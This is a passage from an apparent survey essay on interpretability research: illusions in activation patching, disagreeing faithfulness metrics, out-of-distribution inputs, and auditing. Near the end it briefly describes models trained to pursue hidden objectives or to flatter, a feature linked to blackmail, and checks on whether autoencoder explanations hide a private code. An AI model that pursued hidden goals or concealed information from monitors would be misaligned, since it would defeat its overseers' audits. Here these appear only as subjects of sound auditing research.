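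Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found it in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about two people. They call a direction like $h_1$ disconnected and one like $h_2$ dormant. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying along it changes the output in a chosen way, to find a direction that appeared to encode the order of the names. They applied DAS to the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task.

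An MLP can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons, and the matrix that follows turns their activations into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would mean the preference was gone.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
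|---|---|
| All the neuron activations | −8% |
| Component along the learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction the matrix ignores | 0% |
| Only the rest of that direction | 13.5% |

Copying everything slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying along one learned direction removed almost half of the preference for it. Removing the part of the direction that the matrix ignores eliminated most of that effect, even though that part had no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting a direction this way as a test. A direction they found in the residual stream passed, since its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% without the ignored part.

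The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a part of the model that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing facts in the model's parameters. Such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

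In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these cases are illusions. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and they attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The definition depends on how we describe the hidden state. Instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$, we could use $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_1 - h_2$. The output is then $(a - b)/2$. On real inputs, $a$ and $b$ both vary and both affect the output, but their effects always cancel. Under this description, the edit along (1, 1) changed $a$, which the model really uses, without changing $b$ to cancel the effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, but find it implausible that MLP layers would routinely contain two parts that cancel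 so perfectly. Under both descriptions, the difference between the two inputs does not change the output through this state.

Checking whether the patched state looks normal is only a partial safeguard. It could catch our example, since (0, 1) never occurs on a real input, but a check of length alone would miss it because (0, 1) is exactly as long as (−1, 0) and (1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions produce states outside the normal range. Some of these are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

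### When a part has more effect than the whole

Comparing an edit with a patch of the whole state is more informative. In the two-number example, copying along (1, 1) moves the output to 1, and copying along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), moves it to −1. These effects add up to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole state.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if we split any hidden state into perpendicular parts and patch each part separately, the effects sum to roughly the effect of replacing the whole state. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. A larger effect from patching one direction doesn't mean that direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

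How much larger it can be depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction in which the state changes from one input to the other and the direction that the output reads. When every pair of inputs shares the same readout direction, the approximation gives

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle in the last hidden state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, so the best single direction could have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

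Whether a method finds a direction with a larger effect than the whole hidden state depends on its training objective. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. In 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, the directions DAS learned at the last hidden state had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same starting directions with an objective of matching the whole state's effect. The new directions' effects were typically within 3% of the whole state's, which is good evidence that the excess came from the objective.

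Copying along a learned direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state at earlier layers. In six small models, the effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a film review containing the verb "cherished". Replacing the whole hidden state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while copying along the learned direction had 86%. Nearly all of the extra effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights fixed, so the edit evidently worked mainly by changing where later positions attended. The natural difference between the reviews hardly changed this attention.

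Four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results. Across these models, 58% to 71% of the learned directions' summed effect went beyond what whole-state patching achieved, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz extended the patching to a second part of the sentence. They report this share without a significance test because they had only three grammar tasks for each model.

One recommendation is to report the effect of every learned edit alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. If the learned edit has a larger effect, the excess shouldn't count as evidence about the site. If patching the whole state has no effect, a successful learned edit does not show that the model uses the site. This comparison takes only a few extra runs per pair of inputs.

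But comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state measures only the size of the effects, not how they arise. Makelov and colleagues describe a three-number network in which a misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not detect the problem. They also found that a residual-stream direction they consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Patching the whole state can also miss information that the model reads from several parts of a sentence together.

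### A cause that the explanations leave out

Even a modest edit can succeed for reasons unrelated to the information it is supposed to change, because almost any disturbance moves the output a little. Eftekharizadeh (2026) designed controls for this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a model that explains an answer reuses what caused the answer or makes up a plausible story.

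To give the model's answers a known cause, Eftekharizadeh placed a cue before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. A second prompt repeated the question and the cue, gave X as the model's answer, and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The table shows how much the cue raised the rate of answering X, how many explanations attributed the answer to it, and how well a linear method could recover the cue from hidden states. The last column reports $R^2$, the share of the variation that the method predicts on new questions.

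| Model | Rise in answers matching the cue | Explanations crediting the cue | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.94 |

The cue moved answers by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In three of the four, explanations credited it in 1.8% of cases or fewer. These low rates don't show whether the models used the cue while computing their explanations, because a model could use it without mentioning it. The last column, which measures how easily the cue can be recovered, doesn't show this either. The cue was about as easy to recover in Llama-3.2-1B as in Llama-3.2-3B, although it had less than half the effect on the smaller model's answers.

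Eftekharizadeh therefore tested three kinds of internal evidence, each against a control that could produce a similar result even if the cue's identity had no effect.

A small set of components that accounts for most of the cue's effect on the explanation may be using the cue, or may simply matter for writing any fluent text. The control is a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the control set, below the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh required. The signal also failed a second check because it was too weak relative to its spread.

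**Values copied from the answer.** Eftekharizadeh copied internal values from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, and measured the change in the probabilities of the explanation's first token. On this scale, changing the cue itself has an effect of 1. The copied values had an effect of 0.194, but values from a run with a different cue had an effect of 0.189, so very little of the effect depended on which cue was used. Part of the effect came from misaligned token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected these, the difference between the two cues' effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The test used only 40 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

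**A direction that encodes the cue.** For each question, Eftekharizadeh compared the hidden state when the cue named option $X$ with the hidden state when it named another wrong option, $X'$. The method then fitted one vector $\beta$ for each option letter, so that

$$h(X') - h(X) \approx \beta_{X'} - \beta_X$$

The difference between two of these vectors gives a direction. Eftekharizadeh either erased the hidden state's component along that direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. One control used a random direction that matched the way hidden states normally vary. The other repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled option labels.

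In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the component along the recovered direction had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study. This was clearly larger than the random direction's effect in all three repetitions, so a researcher who used only the random control could have reported a success. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. Eftekharizadeh's rule required that share to be below 50%, even at the upper end of the confidence interval, so the result failed.

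The scrambled direction is a demanding but imperfect control. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together. The scrambled direction also comes from real differences between hidden states under different cues, so it could overlap with directions that carry information about the cue. Its large effect therefore doesn't prove that the original direction had no specific effect. In any case, 0.0028 is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, so the original direction accounts for very little of that effect.

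The two Qwen models gave weaker results. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit had a measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component had a statistically detectable effect, about 0.01% as large as the natural effect.

### Fixing the site in advance

If a researcher tries an edit at every layer and reports the one where it works, the success may be due to luck alone. Eftekharizadeh split the questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. He chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover on the development questions, without considering the effect of any edit. He then analyzed each model once on questions from the test set.

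In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. Without the separate test, the first result would have looked like a small but real effect.

The layer where a cue is easiest to recover is likely to be an early one, where hidden states still closely reflect the words of the prompt. In this study it was layer 2 or 3. An experiment that edits only that layer may therefore miss a later layer that the explanation depends on. Choosing the layer by the size of an edit's effect would address this problem, but only if the researcher made the choice on separate questions and then kept it fixed.

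### One partial pass

Llama-3.2-1B did meet the criterion on one of its two edits. Replacing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.00047, which was larger than under either control in all three repetitions. The scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of that effect.

The edits differed in size, however. Eftekharizadeh gave every direction the same length, but the size of an edit also depends on how much the hidden state changes along that direction. Edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. If an edit's effect grows in proportion to its size, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly half of the effect, which is close to the rule's threshold.

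Changing the cue from $X$ to $X'$ changes which option it names and also makes it disagree with the answer that the model has to explain. The edit may have affected how the model handles that disagreement rather than its memory of which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, along with both alternative explanations, and did not change the criterion afterwards.

### What a failed or successful edit permits

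When an edit fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes "not established", which is a weaker claim than that the model doesn't use the cue. The experiment edited one direction at one token position, but the cue could have acted through several positions, a non-linear code or a change in attention. The cue sentence was also still in the prompt while the model wrote its explanation, so later layers could have retrieved the same information from there.

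*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion. A non-linear method applied to hidden states near the end of an agent's reasoning could predict how decisively the agent would choose an action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. The researchers claim only that their edits failed to control the action, not that the agent makes no use of the information. They had also decoded how decisively the agent would choose, rather than which action it would choose.

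A successful edit can support a stronger claim if the controls are good. Suppose a researcher chooses head L14H7 in advance and copies its whole output from the France prompt to the Japan prompt, and vice versa. Each time, the model names the language of the country in the source prompt. Its answer does not change when the researcher instead adds a random vector of the same length or copies the head's output from a different prompt about the same country. The researcher can then say that this head's output affects which language the model names on prompts like these, and that the effect depends on the country in the source prompt.

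The same experiment does not show that the head is the only route, or that it does the same job when the question is about a capital or the prompt includes two countries. Each new kind of prompt needs its own test, especially since Mohapatra and Bassett found that changing the question can alter how one head influences another. Eftekharizadeh's results are also limited to the case tested, in which the cue was a single sentence added to the prompt so that its effect would be easy to measure. A bias learned in training may be spread across many components, with no sentence in the prompt to remove for comparison.

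## Which measure of faithfulness should count when measures disagree?

An intervention shows how a model responds when something changes. To judge an explanation, a researcher must also decide which responses the explanation should have predicted, and how closely. Several formulas score faithfulness on this basis, and they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Accurate or just convincing

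*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would have to already know how the model reached its decision, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the evidence a person would use doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the model may have relied on something no sensible person would pick, and a faithful explanation has to show that.

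An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached any of its answers.

The difference also appears in real data. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, attention weights were more plausible than LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a model's predictions on many altered copies of a text. Attention scored 0.42 out of 1 for matching the marked passages, and LIME scored 0.28. But LIME was more faithful, as measured by how much the model's confidence fell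 when the words each method ranked highest were removed. The average drop was 0.19 for LIME and 0.13 for attention.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation simpler than the model to be wrong about some inputs. They therefore recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Answering those questions requires a way to measure faithfulness.

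### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for explanations that pick out a set of tokens $R$ as the reason for a prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original prediction after reading the whole text $x$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

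Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when the input contains only the chosen tokens, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those tokens are removed, so higher is better.

Suppose a model classifies the three-word review "great, not bad" as positive. Call the tokens $a$ ("great"), $b$ ("not") and $c$ ("bad"), and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

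| Tokens | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | great not bad | 0.9 |
| a | great | 0.9 |
| b, c | not bad | 0.8 |
| c | bad | 0.3 |
| a, b | great not | 0.4 |

One explanation picks out only $a$, and a rival picks out only $c$:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| {c} | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

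Explanation {a} scores highest on sufficiency and {c} scores highest on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. "Great" is enough to produce the prediction, but removing it barely changes the result, because "not bad" is also praise. "Bad" alone suggests a negative review, but deleting it leaves a stray "not" that counteracts "great".

Other explanations give every token a number. For these, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity:

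$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $\phi$ is the list of numbers in the explanation, and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the researcher chooses. If the changes remove tokens, $I \cdot \phi$ is the sum of the removed tokens' numbers, which should equal the fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

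The result depends heavily on which changes the researcher includes. Removing only "great" from the review lowers the score by 0.1, and removing only "bad" lowers it by 0.5. If these are the only removals, the best explanation uses those numbers and ranks "bad" first. Suppose we also remove "not bad" together, which leaves the score unchanged, and "great not" together, which lowers it by 0.6. No list of numbers fits all four removals. If they are equally likely, the best compromise is 0.35 for "great", 0 for "not" and 0.25 for "bad", which is off by 0.25 on every removal. The model and the formula are the same, but "great" now ranks first.

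Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Gradients are best for tiny changes to one input at a time, and leave-one-out scores for blanking one input at a time. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the others, are best for blanking random groups of inputs with particular probabilities. A low infidelity may therefore show only that the explanation and the test used the same changes.

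Measures of faithfulness often disagree when the methods being compared score similarly. DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven data sets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five of them, by at most 0.015. LIME beat both methods on both measures in six data sets, so the measures can agree when one method is clearly better. Measures also disagree on written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to models' explanations on a set of commonsense questions. The tests disagreed in 48% of cases, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

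### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that these conflicts are not measurement errors. They rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that each one settles which comparisons to make, what counts as agreement between explanation and model, and how to combine the results. For the three measures above, the choices are:

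| Measure | Compare the full input with | Agreement means | Combine by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the chosen tokens alone | the score stays high | nothing to combine |
| Comprehensiveness | everything except the chosen tokens | the score falls | nothing to combine |
| Infidelity | many changed inputs | the predicted change is close to the real one | averaging squared errors |

They also proved that all three measures can conflict at once. Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20 when all are present. Unlike "not" in our review, no input ever lowers the score. Three explanations, which I label here by the two inputs they rank highest, get these results:

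| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations themselves. We can check whether an explanation is faithful only if it makes a definite claim. Someone who highlights the word "great" may mean that the prediction depends on it, or that it is enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so better measurement won't reconcile them. We have to decide what the explanation should tell its reader, which depends on how the reader will use it.

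The argument is convincing for the measures it covers, but the common form includes only measures that compare a model's scores on different inputs, so we should expect all eight to share a basic idea of faithfulness. Some researchers would say that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses whatever the explanation names. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view but don't try to settle whether it is right.

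### Reasons for refusing a loan

Their main example is a case where the law gives explanations a purpose. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and credits each factor with its average effect on the predicted log-odds of default. These credits are called Shapley values, and the lender gives the factors with the largest ones as its reasons.

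Shanklin and colleagues rewrote this procedure as a measure of faithfulness and asked which of its choices the setting justifies.

A reference profile close to the approval line has good support. The notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where they fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor. Another example in the guidance uses the average of all applicants, so the case for a reference near the line rests more on the purpose of the notice than on the rules.

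How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments independently raise them by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each interacting factor. If the applicant's notice lists only the two factors with the highest values, it will list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

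Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor would be counted as contributing. Splitting the effect between them at least avoids that. The law doesn't specify how to divide joint effects, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and they don't examine whether the setting justifies the procedure's definition of agreement or its way of combining results.

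Choosing a measure by purpose narrows the options but doesn't always leave just one. It also lets a lender or developer pick whichever measure makes its explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices and the reasons for them, which at least lets an auditor object.

### Text that nobody would write

The explanation {c} has high comprehensiveness only because the model scored "great not" at 0.4. People rarely write "great not", so training on whole reviews does little to shape how a model scores it. The low score may reflect the loss of "bad" or the oddness of the remaining phrase.

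Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this common way of putting the problem is slightly wrong. For a given trained model, the change in the text must have lowered the score, because nothing else changed. A model that had seen such fragments in training might respond differently, but it would be a different model. They object instead that responses to unfamiliar text depend partly on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The explanation then partly reflects those accidents, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

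One study compared five ways of removing tokens: deleting them, replacing them with a mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, hiding them from attention, and averaging over likely replacements. On sentences from film reviews, setting embeddings to zero reduced the accuracy of BERT models by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking the same tokens. The measured effect of removing a word can therefore depend on how it is removed.

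As a remedy, they trained models on extra copies of each text with random tokens removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on whole texts but rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. Explanations of these models often scored worse, with comprehensiveness up to 24 points lower. The ranking of explanation methods could change too. On one data set, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0 points, where lower is better) but worse for the specially trained ones (31.0 against 27.1). The specially trained models may also rely on different words, so we can't attribute the whole change to a fairer test.

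Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing any of its predictions or explanations on normal test texts. This was possible because the chosen tokens alone, and the text without them, both look unlike normal input. A developer competing on these scores could do the same.

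Another remedy is to delete the supposedly important tokens from the training data and retrain, but this tests the retrained model, not the one that made the decision. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoided this by masking random tokens during fine-tuning, at rates from 0% to 100%, while leaving half of each batch unmasked. They could then test whether masking the important tokens reduced the same model's performance more than masking random ones. They also ran a statistical test for whether the masked texts fell outside the distribution the model was trained on, though passing such a test doesn't prove that they didn't.

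### A definition that a model can be built to meet

In August 2026, a team at the company Guide Labs made this idea part of the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a method of explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the explanation must predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$:

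$$\left|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\right| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the actual change in the score of output token $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change calculated from the explanation alone. The other condition, validity, requires interventions of a kind that the model's training prepared it to handle. Masking a word is valid if the model trained on masked text, and editing an internal value is valid if the new value stays within the range seen in normal use.

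Requiring validity could change the result for "great, not bad". Given "great, not" followed by a mask, a model trained on masked text might well predict that the missing word is "bad" or "boring" and keep its score near 0.9, so the comprehensiveness of {c} would be close to zero. Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token, usually on text without gaps, so a blank has no learned meaning for them.

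The team built a model to meet the definition, Steerling-8B, which learns by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, it also splits each hidden state into contributions from more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled ones, and a remainder. The score of any output token is then an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is that of the remainder. The exactness is less impressive than it sounds. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to explain, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues recognise this and also measure how much of the score passes through concepts, though that figure includes the unlabelled ones.

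The design seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

For input tokens, the evidence that Steerling-8B meets the definition is weaker. The team scores each token by moving gradually from the mask's embedding to the token's own and adding up the gradients along the way. Training included masks and real tokens, but not the mixtures in between. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the concepts, so none checks whether a token's score predicts the effect of masking it.

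### Choosing by purpose or building for one test

Training a model to handle masks makes its scores on masked text more meaningful, but we still have to decide what information an explanation should give. If a mask-trained model gave the same five probabilities for our review, {a} would still do best on sufficiency and {c} on comprehensiveness. The Guide Labs definition narrows the choice because it requires explanations to predict the size of effects, much as infidelity does. A set of tokens alone doesn't predict sizes, so it would need an extra rule. Someone also has to choose the tolerance and the masks to test, and in our example, adding two removals changed which word ranked first.

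Choosing by purpose has the opposite weakness, since even the best-justified measure is of little use if it relies on the model's responses to inputs unlike its training data. This matters less for loans than for text, because replacing one factor on a loan application with another person's value often produces an application somebody could have submitted, although some combinations would be odd. Deleting words from a sentence usually leaves something nobody would write. For text, then, it works best to combine the two approaches by choosing the claim to test according to purpose and training the model to handle the altered inputs so that the test is fair.

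Most models in use had no such training, and outsiders can't retrain them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible as long as nobody averages the results into one score, because an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness doesn't test any clear claim.

Researchers have also tried to test the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows the true explanation in real cases, so the test uses random explanations as the unfaithful ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better on this test than the other measures.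 That is a reason to use them, but it doesn't show which to trust when the two conflict. Telling an explanation from a random one is also an easy test. Models with a known, planted answer allow a stricter one.

### When the explanation is about hidden states

Researchers designed most of these measures for explanations that score or select parts of the input. The basic ideas also apply to a model's internal components, which researchers already test for sufficiency and necessity with patching and ablation. But sufficiency may not narrow the choice of explanation much. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined, 85 sub-networks computed the right answer on their own, so all 85 would have perfect sufficiency.

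Validity is also harder to establish. There is no standard way to make a hidden state "absent". Even if each number in the state stays within its normal range, the network may never produce that combination.

Explanations of hidden states also include a label, which can be wrong even when the numbers are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Even if the concept's contribution perfectly predicted the effect of every edit, a reader would still misunderstand what the edit changed. They therefore separately require evidence that the label is accurate.

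Which method looks best can depend on the measure. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used several methods to score 116 features from sparse autoencoders, then steered each feature to measure its effect. It tested whether features with higher scores had larger effects (importance) and whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.26 on importance but −0.05 on direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. A probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41 on direction.

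Someone deciding which features to inspect first might therefore use SHAP, though 0.26 is a weak guide. Someone planning to suppress a feature needs to know the direction of its effect, so the probe weights would be a better choice.

Importance scores also depended on where the intervention was applied. Steering only at the last token gave higher scores than steering at every token. The paper suggests this is because the explanations described a particular token position, so steering at every token tested a broader claim. An explanation can therefore score low under steering at every token even if it is right about the position it describes.

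## Can an interpretation find or predict behaviour that its author did not know about?

Nobody knows the true explanation of a model's behaviour, so researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness against a stand-in, such as the effect of deleting words. The evidence is even weaker when they check an explanation on the same examples that suggested it. Suppose a researcher collects twenty transcripts in which a model flatters the user, finds a learned feature that is active in all of them, and names it "flattery". The feature may respond to any polite text, but the researcher couldn't tell from those twenty transcripts.

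A test with a known answer can show whether an interpretation finds behaviour its author did not know about. Someone else puts a flaw into the model without telling the researcher, who then looks for it using the model's hidden states. A colleague can look for the same flaw using only the model's outputs. If the colleague finds it just as often, the researcher didn't need the hidden states.

### Three ways to know the answer

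Most of these tests use planted behaviours. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it blind. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

Someone who trains a model to flatter knows what it does but not which attention heads do it. To test claims about mechanisms, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. One way is to write a program by hand and compile it into the weights of a small transformer. Such a network would settle the kind of question that Méloux and colleagues had to leave open when 85 sub-networks all computed XOR. But compiled networks are small and tidy, and a method that recovers their programs may fail on a network that learned its program through training.

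The third design is to write down a prediction before observing the behaviour. It works on ordinary models because running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right. Anthropic's researchers did this on a small scale when they used a feature's connections to predict which single desperation feature would lead to blackmail.

A planted flaw is a fair test only if the auditor can't find it by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to find flaws in medical prediction models by sending them inputs and reading the predictions. The researchers added each flaw inside the tool that returned the predictions, and removed anything from the tool's error messages that might expose it. Before the runs, they checked all 32 models to make sure a flawed one answered in the same form as its clean original.

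### Turning a hidden state into text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no labels and produces explanations anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to translate hidden states into English and back. The verbaliser $V$ receives one hidden state $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor $R$ reads only that text and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimises the average squared error:

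$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The reconstructor is trained by regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. An untrained copy writes nonsense about a hidden state, so the team first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original texts.

Reconstruction is scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for a perfect copy. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Reconstructions from the text therefore still miss 20% to 40% of the variance.

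A text can score highly and still be false, just as an ordinary autoencoder can scramble its features without increasing its error. If the verbaliser swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every text that should be about rabbits would be about mice, but the score would stay the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective requires the text to match the meaning of the hidden state. They rely on the initial training with summaries, and on a penalty for straying too far from it, to keep the text meaningful.

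They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the content rather than the exact wording. However, this doesn't show that the content is true, because a paraphrase preserves false statements as well as true ones.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify a hidden state, not whether it describes that state correctly. Picking one hidden state out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, which a few arbitrary words can carry. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite a similar system by Chalnev whose texts picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7%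 of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same hidden states.

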